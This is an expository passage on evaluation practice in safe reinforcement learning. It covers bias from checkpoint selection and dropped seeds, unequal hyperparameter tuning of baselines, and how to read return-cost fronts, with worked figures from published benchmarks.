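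Choosing the checkpoint with one set of episodes and evaluating it on fresh ones fixes this. The noise in the fresh episodes is independent of the choice, so the fresh score is unbiased for the chosen policy. In the example above, the selected checkpoint's measured cost would average 26 on re-evaluation, and the usual tests would apply again.

Yun and colleagues followed this procedure in their comparison of provably safe methods. They used ten episodes per evaluation to select one checkpoint for each of ten seeds, then evaluated that checkpoint on 1,000 new episodes. One of their baselines, model predictive shielding, switches to a recovery controller when it predicts that the planned action would leave it unable to recover safely. On the lane-keeping task, this baseline was safe in 97.8% of the new episodes, and its largest violation was 0.67 metres. A policy with that failure rate has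 an 80% chance of completing ten episodes without a violation. If the paper had reported scores from the selection episodes, most of the ten checkpoints would probably have shown no violations.

Ten episodes are a weak basis for choosing, though. With the episode-to-episode spread assumed above, the noise in each checkpoint's cost is 6.3, so choosing between policies whose costs differ by one or two units is close to random. This makes the selected policy worse than it could be, but it doesn't bias the policy's reported score. Yun and colleagues also don't specify the selection criterion where they describe the procedure. Selecting for low tracking error could favour different methods than selecting for safety.

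Fresh episodes have three further limits:

- The score describes a whole procedure, in which someone trains a policy, tests K checkpoints and deploys the winner. An engineer who can't test K policies before deployment should not expect the same result, and a fair comparison needs the same K for every method.
- The procedure yields one deployable policy per seed, and the average describes what to expect from one run. An engineer who trains ten runs and deploys only the best needs another round of selection and another set of fresh episodes. An engineer with one run needs to know how bad it could be, which is why the worst-seed results of Yun and colleagues are useful. SAC-Lag's worst seed, for example, had no safe episodes on the lane-keeping task.
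- The evaluation episodes stay fresh only once. If the chosen checkpoint fails and the researcher goes back for another, those episodes have become part of the selection.

### Offline training

Keswani and colleagues explain that offline safe reinforcement learning is meant to avoid the violations that exploration could cause. Choosing a checkpoint by running candidates in the environment defeats that purpose. Testing 20 checkpoints for 20 episodes each requires 400 episodes of interaction, many of them with policies that may be unsafe. Re-evaluating the selected checkpoint on fresh episodes removes the statistical bias from selection, but the selection itself still requires this potentially unsafe interaction.

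A researcher can avoid online selection by fixing the number of training updates in advance and reporting the last checkpoint. The researcher can still evaluate that policy in a simulator, but the result doesn't affect which policy they report. If online selection is part of the method, the paper should state how many episodes it used and how much cost they incurred, and should give every baseline the same allowance.

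Recorded data can also support selection with a statistical guarantee. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, choose which recorded episodes an agent should imitate. They score every episode for safety, then test a series of score thresholds from strict to loose. Each test uses a sample of 200 labelled episodes to check whether more than 25% of the episodes selected at that threshold are unsafe. They stop at the first threshold that fails. Because they fix the order of the thresholds before drawing the sample, the chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%, even though every test uses the same labels.

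Their method certified a selection on four of 15 tasks. The guarantee covers the training data and not the resulting policy, whose cost they measure separately. But the same kind of test could be used on checkpoints when interaction is allowed. A researcher could test the latest checkpoint first and work backwards, stop at the first one not shown to be safe, and choose among those that passed.

### Dropped seeds

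Leaving out a failed run is also a form of selection. If n runs have normally distributed costs with standard deviation s, dropping the highest lowers the average by about m_n·s/(n − 1), where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The reduction is 0.42s with three runs, 0.29s with five and 0.17s with ten. For a method with a true cost of 26 and s = 3, dropping the highest of three runs would lower the expected average to 24.7, below the limit of 25.

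The effect is larger when one run fails badly. In Yan's HardMove result, the published average and standard deviation imply that one run had a cost of about 6 and the other two had costs close to zero. Without that run, the average would be about 0.25 instead of 2.17, and H-CVPO would pass. On Parking with a limit of 1.0, the return of 23.3 ± 26.9 fits two runs at about 39 and one at about −8. Dropping the low run would raise the average return by two thirds. Yan kept both runs and listed the three seeds used throughout, so a reader can see that none is missing.

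If a run fails for a reason unrelated to the method, such as a power cut or a full disk, the researcher can repeat it with the same seed. A run that diverges, or that crashes the simulator because the policy applied extreme forces, is a result. Starting new seeds until ten runs finish leaves these failures out of the reported results.

A paper should state how many runs the researchers started, how many finished and why the others stopped. If a failed run left a saved checkpoint, the checkpoint's score can go into the average. If it left no checkpoint, the paper can count the run as a failure to produce a safe policy and report the averages for the remaining runs separately. Setting the failed run's cost to zero would make the method look safer because the run crashed.

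## Hyperparameter tuning and unequal baselines

Researchers select checkpoints within a training run. They also select between runs when they try several hyperparameter settings for a method and report results for the best one.

### What the published interval leaves out

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, call the usual procedure tune-and-report. Researchers search for a good hyperparameter setting, by hand or with an optimization program. They then train agents with the chosen setting on several seeds and report the average performance and its interval.

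If the seeds are new, the average is free of the bias that comes from picking a maximum. But the interval treats the setting as given, whereas a second team repeating the search might choose a different one. Let μ be the true average score of the chosen setting, s the standard deviation between runs and n the number of test runs. If s is the same for every setting, the reported average x̄ varies over repetitions of the whole procedure with variance

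$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \text{Var}(\mu) + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

The published interval reflects only the second term. With s = 5 and ten test runs, it is ±3.6. If repeated searches lead to settings whose true averages have a standard deviation of 4, the reported score has a standard deviation of 4.3. Using 100 test runs would narrow the interval to ±1.0 but reduce the score's standard deviation only to 4.0.

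Patterson and colleagues propose a bootstrap that includes the hyperparameter search. They train agents N times with each setting, resample each setting's runs with replacement, and pick the setting with the best resampled average. They then repeat the resampling and selection. The spread of the winning scores includes uncertainty about which setting is best. The scores are still too high, because the same runs are used to pick the winner and to score it. Scoring each winner on the runs left out of its resample would fix this.

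### Unequal effort

Tune-and-report also does not account for how much each method was tuned. Jordan and colleagues give the extreme example of an algorithm that lists every parameter of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would find the best policy, so the algorithm would look perfect without learning anything.

Researchers know their own method best and spend months tuning it, but they often leave the baselines at default settings. Patterson and colleagues show the effect on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. DQN with settings tuned for another task looked much worse than a supposedly new algorithm, but did far better once they retuned it.

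Tuning in the Sauté RL paper favored the new method on some tasks and its main competitor, TRPO-Lagrangian, on others. On the Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues searched over four hyperparameters for their own method and left TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO at their defaults. On two other tasks, a double pendulum and a robot arm called Reacher, they tuned TRPO-Lagrangian and left their own method at its defaults.

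### The CRAX sweeps

Tomilin and colleagues published enough of their tuning to show how much it can matter. They tested four methods on the first level of three tasks, changing one setting at a time, with three seeds per setting and 300 million steps per run. The settings were:

- the learning rate (default 0.0005);
- the entropy coefficient, which rewards random behavior (0.005);
- the discount factor γ (0.99);
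- GAE λ, which sets how much the agent relies on observed rewards, rather than its own predictions, when it judges an action (0.95);
- PPO's clip, which limits how much one update can change the probability of an action (0.3).

The table shows the return on Point Push, with the cost in brackets. The limit is 25.

| Setting changed | FOCOPS | P3O | PID-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
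| None | 50.3 (24.2) | 34.0 (25.3) | 31.4 (25.2) | 25.3 (24.6) |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 49.8 (24.6) | 20.9 (25.8) | 8.5 (25.0) | 10.1 (24.7) |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 47.7 (24.9) | 60.2 (25.3) | 58.4 (24.7) | 51.4 (25.1) |
| Entropy 0 | 53.5 (26.4) | 9.8 (24.6) | 4.0 (21.1) | 4.7 (24.6) |
| Entropy 0.02 | 29.3 (24.8) | 74.5 (25.7) | 69.7 (24.9) | 70.1 (25.0) |
| γ 0.95 | 43.2 (24.3) | 39.7 (25.8) | 38.3 (25.0) | 33.8 (25.1) |
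| γ 0.995 | 48.0 (25.3) | 23.4 (25.5) | 23.0 (24.9) | 14.7 (25.1) |
| GAE λ 0.9 | 47.3 (24.6) | 38.0 (25.0) | 27.6 (25.0) | 19.9 (24.8) |
| GAE λ 0.99 | 48.4 (25.0) | 31.6 (25.2) | 30.0 (25.0) | 21.3 (25.0) |
| Clip 0.2 | not used | 66.7 (25.4) | 75.3 (24.9) | 74.7 (25.1) |
| Clip 0.1 | not used | 82.1 (25.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 81.2 (24.9) |

FOCOPS clearly leads at the default settings. Lowering the clip to 0.1 raises the other three methods to 81 or 82, far above any FOCOPS result in the table. Their costs stay near the limit, although only PPO-Lagrangian's is below it. Three seeds are few, but the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, because all three methods improved by similar amounts and a clip of 0.2 gave results in between.

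The main CRAX results, in which FOCOPS wins Point Push by a wide margin, use the default clip of 0.3. FOCOPS doesn't use the clip, so an unsuitable value hurts only the other three methods. Tomilin and colleagues say in their main text that a lower clip would put those three ahead, but they don't adjust their count of wins. Three of FOCOPS's six wins are on Point Push, one at each level. The clip sweep covers only the first level, so it doesn't show whether FOCOPS would still win at the other two.

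FOCOPS also improved in a second sweep, which used 500 million steps per run and varied the settings specific to each safe method. Its return on Point Push rose from 52.8 to 71.2, with a cost of 24.0, when the weight that keeps it close to its previous policy was reduced from 1.5 to 0.5. PPO-Lagrangian's 81.2 is still higher and took fewer steps, but a gap of ten between three-seed averages is too small to establish which method is better. With the same default settings, PID-Lagrangian's return on this task was 31.4 in the first sweep, 20.8 in the second and 17.2 in the main results.

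Setting the clip to 0.1 also changes the winner on the other two tasks under CRAX's rule for wins. On Point Goal, FOCOPS leads at the defaults with 36.8, but PPO-Lagrangian leads with 37.2 when the clip is 0.1. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm reaches for targets, FOCOPS scores 112.9 at the defaults, while the other three methods score below 50 and exceed the cost limit. With a clip of 0.1, P3O leads with 116.4, and its cost falls from 32.2 to 22.1. These new leads are small, so the methods are probably about equally good on both tasks once tuned.

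Changing one hyperparameter at a time misses combinations. For example, nobody tested a clip of 0.1 with an entropy coefficient of 0.02, although each helped on its own. Trying every combination of three values for five hyperparameters would take 243 configurations per method instead of 11. The amount of tuning also differed between methods. Across both sweeps, the published tables cover 15 configurations for PID-Lagrangian and P3O, 13 for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, five for PPO-Sauté, and only the defaults for CRPO and PPO with a fixed penalty.

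### Two verdicts on PID-Lagrangian

Two 2022 papers by largely the same team reached different conclusions about the PID-Lagrangian baseline. In February, Sootla and colleagues reported in the Sauté RL paper that PID-Lagrangian's final performance was similar to TRPO-Lagrangian's "even after significant tuning efforts", although its training was somewhat more stable. They tested PID-Lagrangian on Reacher and on two simple goal tasks in which a robot has to get around one fixed hazard. With the point robot, PID-Lagrangian had a return of 2.90 and a cost of 18.2, compared with 2.96 and 19.2 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

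*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., June 2022) reported that further tuning had given PID-Lagrangian very strong performance. The experiments used six standard Safety Gym tasks, and PID-Lagrangian earned much more return than the earlier baselines where there were results to compare.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In the February goal tasks, the team set the cost limit at roughly the average cost of plain TRPO. With the point robot, plain TRPO had a cost of 16.2 and the limit was 20, so the limit didn't bind and a better way of adjusting the multiplier couldn't help much. The limit did bind on Reacher, where plain TRPO had a cost of 18.2 and the limit was 10, but the Lagrangian methods failed to converge on that task.

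The best settings also varied greatly between tasks. In the June paper, the team tried four values for the gain on accumulated violation and six for the gain on current violation. The best value they found for the gain on current violation ranged from 0.05 on CarGoal1 to 5 on PointButton1. They used 0.1 in both papers for the simple goal task that the papers share, which is one-fiftieth of the best value for PointButton1.

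The February paper compared its new method against PID-Lagrangian, while the June paper built a new method on top of it. The team therefore had more reason to tune PID-Lagrangian well in June, though neither paper shows that this affected their effort. A claim that a baseline doesn't help is more convincing when the paper lists the settings tried and shows that the cost limit binds.

### What tuning should optimise

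A hyperparameter search in safe reinforcement learning needs a rule for comparing settings on both return and cost. Choosing the setting with the highest return favours unsafe settings. In the CRAX sweep for PPO-Sauté, the setting with the highest return on Reacher Reach (194.4) had a cost of 102.2. Choosing by lowest cost can favour an agent that has learned nothing useful. On Point Goal, PPO-Sauté's lowest cost was 0.2, with a return of −0.6.

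The natural rule is to choose the highest return among the settings that meet the limit, but the choice then depends on tiny differences in cost. Of the five P3O settings in the second sweep on Point Push, the best one with a cost below 25 had a return of 34.0. With a tolerance of 5%, the winner is a setting with a return of 63.3 and a cost of 26.2. A smoother rule subtracts a charge for any excess:

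$$\text{score}(h) = J_R(h) - w \max\big(J_C(h) - d,\; 0\big),$$

where h is a setting and w is the price of one unit of excess cost. For P3O, w = 5 selects the setting with a cost of 26.2, w = 30 selects one with 25.6 and w = 100 selects one with 24.6. Researchers should fix w before the search and then test the chosen setting against the actual limit with new seeds.

Settings tuned at one cost limit may fail at another. PPO with a fixed penalty is the simplest case, because its training doesn't use the limit at all. In CRAX, its cost on Point Goal is 10.2, which is safe at a limit of 25 but would break a limit of 5. Someone who needed the stricter limit would have to search for a new penalty weight. (Reporting the results for every weight would give a return-cost front.)

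A similar problem can affect P3O if its penalty weight is fixed. The weight must be at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier, which is roughly the extra return available from raising the limit by one unit. PPO-Lagrangian's returns in CRAX at limits of 15, 25 and 35 suggest that this multiplier is larger at stricter limits. A weight that is just sufficient at 25 could therefore be too small at 15.

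PPO-Lagrangian adapted to all three limits in that experiment, as its adjustable multiplier should allow. To support the same claim about another method, researchers could tune it at one limit and test it at others without further changes.

### Equal budgets and results for each budget

Patterson and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, testing the same number of settings for every method. If one method has a single hyperparameter and gets six values, a method with two hyperparameters might get three values of one and two of the other. If an optimization program chooses the settings, every method should get the same number of search rounds, training steps and seeds. The search can still be unfair if one method's range misses its good values. Patterson and colleagues therefore also suggest using tasks on which earlier work has shown the baseline does well, since its developers probably tuned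 it carefully there.

A fixed budget still gives only one comparison. Researchers can instead show how performance depends on the number of settings tried. Suppose they have tested M settings, with scores x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_M. If someone tries k of them at random and keeps the best, the expected score is

$$B(k) = \sum_{i=k}^{M} x_i\, \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{M}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that setting i is the best of the k. The next table applies this to the Point Push sweep, which has 11 settings for PPO-Lagrangian and nine for FOCOPS. Any setting whose cost exceeds the limit by more than 5% gets a return of zero, which affects one FOCOPS setting.

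| Settings tried | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| 2 | 53.1 | 48.1 |
| 3 | 62.7 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 73.2 | 49.8 |

FOCOPS is slightly better for someone who can try only one setting, but PPO-Lagrangian is better for anyone who can try more. The exact values depend on which settings Tomilin and colleagues chose to test, and they are slightly too high because each setting is selected and scored on the same three runs. Still, the table is more useful than a comparison at only the default settings or only the best ones. Producing it also requires no extra training if researchers keep the results of their search.

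### One setting for every task

Another option is to require each method to use one hyperparameter setting across the whole benchmark. Researchers can choose the setting on a few tasks and keep it for the rest, as developers of Atari agents did when they tuned on five of 57 games. This prevents a method from benefiting from separate tuning on each task, but the result depends on how well the tuning tasks represent the others.

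Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a method relies on tuning for each task. Let Γ(e, h) be the normalized score of setting h on task e, and let E be the number of tasks. The sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h).$$

The first term is the average score when each task uses its own best setting, and the second is the average score when all tasks share the best single setting. A method with Φ = 0 scores as well on average with one shared setting as it does with a separate setting for each task.

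The first CRAX sweep gives a rough estimate of PPO-Lagrangian's sensitivity to tuning on three tasks. If each return is divided by the best return of any of the four methods within 5% of the cost limit, PPO-Lagrangian scores 0.99 when tuned separately for each task and 0.97 with a clip of 0.1 on every task. Its sensitivity, Φ, is therefore only about 0.02, but it scores 0.51 with the default settings. PPO-Lagrangian needed tuning once for the benchmark rather than once for each task, so a low Φ does not mean that untuned defaults are a fair baseline.

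Adkins and colleagues applied their measure to PPO and six variants that rescale the agent's observations or learning signals. They tested 625 hyperparameter settings of each algorithm on five simulated robots, with 200 runs per setting on each robot, for more than four million runs in total. No variant clearly improved performance while reducing sensitivity. Three of the variants rescale PPO's estimates of how much better an action is than average. All three improved tuned performance but also raised sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose more than performance. Part of their apparent advantage therefore came from tuning them separately for each task.

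A second measure counts how many hyperparameters need tuning for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. This distinguishes methods with one sensitive hyperparameter from methods with several. Both measures depend on the tasks and values tested, and adding easy tasks can make a method look less sensitive. Both also consider only return, so for safe reinforcement learning, the maxima should be taken only over settings that meet the cost limit, or should use a score that penalizes violations.

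### Including the search in the score

Jordan and colleagues go further and remove the separate tuning phase. They evaluate only complete algorithms, which need no settings from the user. An existing algorithm becomes complete when it includes a procedure for choosing its hyperparameters, such as sampling them randomly from stated ranges at the start of each run. Every run then counts towards the result, and the confidence interval includes the effect of the hyperparameters.

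To combine tasks, they convert each score into the share of a reference algorithm's runs that did no better. If X_{i,j} is the score of algorithm i on task j, and F_{k,j} gives this share for reference algorithm k, the overall score is

$$y_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_{j,k}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F_{k,j}(X_{i,j})\big].$$

The weights q come from a game in which one player picks an algorithm to get a high score, and the other picks the task and the reference algorithm to keep the score low. An algorithm therefore can't rise in the ranking just because the benchmark contains many versions of a task that suits it.

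One study tested 11 algorithms on 15 small tasks, running each algorithm 10,000 times on each task. Almost all of the algorithms could perform well with good hyperparameter settings. They differed mainly in how often they reached that level and how often they failed. Two algorithms that adapt their own learning rates scored highest, at 0.46 and 0.44, and the third scored 0.16. PPO scored lowest, at 0.05, although its interval overlapped with those of the eight algorithms ranked just above it.

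This approach needs many runs. Jordan and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 10,000 per algorithm and task. A PPO run on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes in CRAX, so 10,000 runs would take about three months on one GPU. The ranking also depends on the ranges the settings are drawn from. PPO's low score comes from settings drawn from the chosen ranges, and those settings may be much worse than the ones an experienced user would start with.

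### Users do tune

One objection to these remedies is that practitioners tune their agents, so a benchmark should compare methods at their best. Adkins and colleagues similarly criticize random settings for not reflecting how people tune. The objection is reasonable when the user has a fast simulator and the simulated task is close to the real one. Tuned scores are then the relevant ones, if every method had the same search budget and the paper states it. Results for several budgets are better still, because users can look up the results for the number of settings they can try.

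The objection is weaker when an agent trains on a real system. Patterson and colleagues give the example of cooling a data centre, where testing even a handful of hyperparameter settings may be unrealistic. An engineer might tune on related simulated tasks, or on a simulator learned from recorded data, but learned simulators often become inaccurate over long episodes.

Tuning on a real system also creates a safety risk. The search for PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push took 33 training runs (11 settings with three seeds each) to find one good setting. On a physical robot, any of those runs could cause damage. A paper that presents a method as safe to train on real equipment should therefore add the violations from the search to those from the final run.

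## Return-cost fronts in place of single points

Tuning and testing a method at one cost limit does not show how it performs at others. A return-cost front plots the return a method reaches over a range of costs, so readers can look up the return at a cost they would accept.

### Two meanings of "Pareto"

Papers use the term Pareto front for two different plots. One compares several methods at a single cost limit and highlights those that no other method dominates. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the term this way for a plot of racing agents with one point per method. The other, a return-cost front, shows how one method's return and cost change as its cost limit or penalty weight changes.

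Comparing methods at a single cost limit can hide which one is better. Suppose method X has a return of 30 and a cost of 24, and method Y has a return of 22 and a cost of 10. Neither dominates the other, so Y seems the better choice for a cautious user. But if X has a return of 26 when retrained with a cost limit of 10, X is the better choice even for that user, and only a front for each method would show this.

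### Sweeping limits and sweeping λ

Researchers can draw a front by training a method at several cost limits. This tests the whole method as a user would run it, including whether it meets the limit it is given. The horizontal axis should show the measured cost rather than the limit, because a method trained with a limit of 10 may have a cost of 27.

Researchers can also hold the multiplier λ fixed during training and repeat this for several values. A λ sweep separates the return-cost trade-off from the rule that adjusts λ, but researchers can't choose the resulting costs in advance, and the points may bunch together. Some methods, such as CRPO, have no multiplier, so a comparison that includes them needs a sweep over cost limits.

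### The winner depends on the limit

Spoor and colleagues used both approaches in a study first posted in October 2025 and revised in March 2026. On each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, evenly spaced on a log scale from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds per value. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and smoothed the results into a curve. From the curve they read off the λ that should produce a chosen cost. They then compared this fixed λ with the gradient-ascent and PID updates at cost limits of 10 and 25 on four navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 on four running tasks.

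The table shows which setting within the limit has the highest return, with that return in brackets. The last column lists the cost limits that the paper recommends for future work.

| Task | Best at the stricter limit | Best at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | Fixed (43.4) | PID (46.1) | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | Gradient ascent (6.6) | None within the limit | 15, 40 |
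| PointButton1 | Gradient ascent (0.5) | PID (5.4) | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | Gradient ascent (0.6) | PID (5.5) | 10, 50 |
| HopperVelocity | Gradient ascent (1,683) | PID (1,713) | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2dVelocity | Gradient ascent (3,128) | Gradient ascent (3,400) | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | PID (2,965) | Fixed (4,089) | 5, 400 |
| AntVelocity | PID (3,332) | Gradient ascent (2,727) | 5, 400 |

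The winner changes with the cost limit on six of the eight tasks, but some of these changes could be noise. On PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier leads gradient ascent by 1.0 at a limit of 10, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to 5.2. At a limit of 25, PID leads the fixed multiplier by 0.9, with an interval from about 0 to 1.9. The fixed multiplier's cost at that limit was also only 4.8, so it left most of the limit unused.

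The results show more clearly how well each update follows a change in the limit. On PointGoal1, gradient ascent had a cost of 9.1 at a limit of 10 and 25.5 at a limit of 25. PID barely responded, with costs of 27.5 and 30.8. This may be due to its settings, since Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID configuration, with a gain of 0.0001 on the accumulated violation. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a steady excess of 17 at the limit of 10 would raise it from 1 to about 4 by the end of training, which is below the fixed value of 4.67 chosen for that limit.

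AntVelocity shows why results for different cost limits belong on one plot. Among the results for a limit of 400, gradient ascent has the highest return, 2,727. But the PID agents trained for a limit of 25 had a return of 3,332 at a cost of 18.6, so they would be the better choice even for a user who only needs to stay within 400.

### The slope as a measure of restrictiveness

Spoor and colleagues measure how restrictive a limit is by the slope of the front, dR/dC, which is the extra return available per extra unit of cost. On PointCircle1, the front is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it. On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant. The recommended limits for each task fall on both steep and flatter parts of its front, and none of them is the customary 25.

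The slope also gives the return lost to a safety margin. On PointGoal1, gradient ascent gained 16.2 units of return for 16.5 units of cost between the two limits, or about one for one. Training with a limit of 23.4 instead of 25 would therefore reduce its return by about 1.6, or 7%. On PointCircle1, gradient ascent had about the same return at a cost of 9.6 as at 19.9, so a margin there would barely reduce return.

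Slopes are hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the units of return and cost. Doubling every reward doubles the slope without making the limit more restrictive. The slope also depends on the training method. In a smaller experiment on PointCircle1, with 15 values of λ and five seeds, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier produced a different curve from PPO, and PPO had the better trade-off. Limits chosen from PPO's curve may therefore be less informative for another algorithm.

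### Why the ideal front is concave

Let R*(d) be the highest return that any policy can reach with a true cost of at most d. Plotting R* against d gives the ideal front, which real training can only approach.

The ideal front is concave, so its slope never increases as the cost limit rises. Suppose policy A has a cost of 0 and a return of 10, and policy B has a cost of 50 and a return of 30. An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them has an expected cost of 25 and an expected return of 20. Other odds give every other point on the straight line from A to B, so the ideal front must lie on or above that line. The same is true for any two points on the front.

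Concavity connects the front to λ. For any λ ≥ 0, define

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi}\big[J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big].$$

A policy within the limit has J_C − d ≤ 0, so the bracket is at least as large as its return. Therefore g(λ) is never below R*(d). The duality gap is the smallest value of g(λ) minus R*(d). Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that this gap is zero for a general class of policies. The result is surprising because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the return is not a concave function of the policy.

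Maximising J_R − λJ_C means sliding a line of slope λ down until it touches the front. If the front is concave, some line touches it at every limit d, and where the front is smooth, the ideal λ is the front's slope at d. Paternain and colleagues conclude that solving the constrained problem and setting the weights by hand trace the same front. For neural networks, the result holds only approximately, and only if the network can represent a rich enough set of policies. It also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy for a given λ.

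### How a λ sweep skips part of the front

A λ sweep can still leave gaps in the front. Suppose the ideal front between A and B is a straight line with a slope of 0.4. At λ = 0.39, A scores 10 and B scores 30 − 19.5 = 10.5, so B is the best policy. At λ = 0.41, B scores 9.5, so A is the best policy. At λ = 0.4, every point on the line ties. No value of λ makes the policy with a cost of 25 the unique best choice, although it is the best policy under a cost limit of 25.

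*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with one adjustable probability, in which the environment's behavior is uncertain and the policy has to perform well in the worst case. The best value of that probability jumps between 0 and 1 when λ crosses a critical value, so a sweep over λ misses everything in between. The duality gap is above zero in this example, so even the ideal λ may not solve the constrained problem. The gap disappears when the transition probabilities are known exactly.

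The return-cost front could plausibly have straight stretches in the running tasks, which add a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. A robot could run slowly for part of the episode and as fast as possible for the rest. Return and cost would then both rise roughly in proportion to the time it spends running fast.

The HalfCheetahVelocity results look like such a jump. With the fixed λ chosen for a cost limit of 400, the ten runs had a mean cost of 284 (standard deviation 428) and a mean return of 4,089 (standard deviation 1,972). These figures are consistent with seven runs with a cost near 20 and a return near 2,860, and three with a cost near 900 and a return near 6,950. Other splits are possible, but the low group closely matches the agents trained with the larger λ chosen for a limit of 25, which had a return of 2,862. If this reading is right, no run produced a policy near the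 published average, and three of the ten runs behind the winning result had more than twice the permitted cost.

The training rule may have contributed to the jump. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the return gradient before multiplying it by λ. With exact gradients, the longer term would then determine the effect of every small step, which would raise return if λ were below 1 and lower cost if λ were above 1. A sweep over λ would therefore reach only the two ends of the front. Noise in real gradient estimates weakens this effect, but λ in these experiments still isn't the constant penalty weight that the theory assumes.

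### Can the Hopper curve be a true front?

Spoor and colleagues' published curve for HopperVelocity is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. The ideal front can't have this shape, because its slope can't increase.

Mixing policies can improve on the returns in the flat part of the front. Gradient-ascent agents with a limit of 25 had an average return of 1,683 and an average cost of 24.5, while fixed-multiplier agents with a limit of 400 averaged 1,980 and 429. Using the fixed-multiplier agents in 80% of episodes and the gradient-ascent agents in the rest would give a return of about 1,920 at a cost of 348. The PID agents had almost the same cost, 347, but a return of only 1,713. If the averages are accurate, there are better policies at that cost than the ones training found.

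However, the averages may be inaccurate. The fixed multiplier's return has a 95% interval of ±446, so noise alone could produce the gain at the high-cost end. Smoothing could also produce it. The paper suggests smoothing to explain why, over a small range of λ in the same data, return unexpectedly falls as the allowed cost rises. The λ chosen for the limit of 400, 0.07, also lies outside the range of the sweep.

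Concavity is a useful check on any published front. Where a measured curve bends upwards by more than its error bars allow, training has missed better policies, and the cost limit is not necessarily more restrictive there.

### Sweeps on other benchmarks

The CRAX results agree better with the theory. For PPO-Lagrangian, Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering the limit from 25 to 15 changed return more than raising it from 25 to 35, as expected if the front is concave. Three limits are the minimum for this check and too few to locate where the slope changes.

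Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) introduced *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, in which agents see only first-person images. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with one cost limit above the default and one below it. Stricter limits lowered return on the easiest level, but on some tasks the change in return was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

They also studied PPO with a fixed cost penalty, using different weights for the penalty. The main results contain two points of such a sweep, because plain PPO is the same method with a weight of zero. The table shows both points for Armament Burden, a task in which the agent collects weapons and slows down if it carries too many.

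| Level | Plain PPO: return | Plain PPO: cost | With penalty: return | With penalty: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.68 | 109.30 | 5.47 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 4.24 | 99.59 | 7.59 | 6.20 |

The penalty lowers return but improves safety at level 1, while at level 2 it improves both. On an ideal front, return can't fall as the permitted cost rises, because any policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one, so plain PPO must have missed a better policy at level 2. The penalty may have helped the agent learn to avoid overloading itself, which also makes it faster.

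### Fronts that mislead

When a front is drawn from one run per setting, noise can look like a trade-off. Tetteh and Fleming tested their new method on a car race with concrete barriers. They trained the baseline, a version of PPO-Lagrangian, at two extra cost limits with one seed each to place the new method on the baseline's front.

| Agent | Cost limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
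| Baseline | 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| Baseline | 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 |
| New method | 25 | 31.8 | 22.5 |

The middle row matches the three-seed average in the paper's main results, where the cost has a standard deviation of 6.1. The baseline's three costs differ by less than that, so they show one operating point measured three times. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the new method lies off the baseline's front, but the baseline has no point near a cost of 22.5, so its return at that cost is unknown. The baseline was still over the limit at the end of every run, so λ was still rising. Longer training or a larger fixed λ might have supplied the missing point.

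The returns in this comparison are also questionable, because most of the return in the table probably comes from a bonus rather than progress in the race. Both agents receive up to 0.1 per step, or up to 100 over 1,000 steps, when a vision-language model rates the camera image as matching a description of good driving. Plain PPO, which has no bonus, had a return of 1.3, and the new method's return averaged 0.07 on separate test episodes.

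Points taken from training curves cause a different problem. A single run passes through many combinations of return and cost. The non-dominated ones can look like a front, but they include lucky measurements, and a user can't obtain one of them by setting a limit. Mani and colleagues avoid this by using one point per training configuration. They vary the initial λ of a PID-Lagrangian method and report that SHAPO improves its Pareto frontier. In Safety Gym, their safety axis is the cost rate over all of training, so their plot shows how much harm the agent caused while learning. That suits a paper on safe exploration, but it doesn't show the trade-off between final policies.

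Pooling runs from different seeds before removing dominated points favours methods with more runs. *Benchmarking MOEAs for solving continuous multi-objective RL problems* (Hernández and Santana, 2025) compares evolutionary algorithms on robot tasks with two or three rewards, and draws each algorithm's front from the union of all its runs. Adding a run can only move such a front outwards or leave it unchanged. If returns at one setting have a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs is expected to be 3.1 above the average, and the best of three only 1.7. The same method would look 1.4 units better with ten runs than with three. The paper's statistical tests use separate runs, which avoids this bias.

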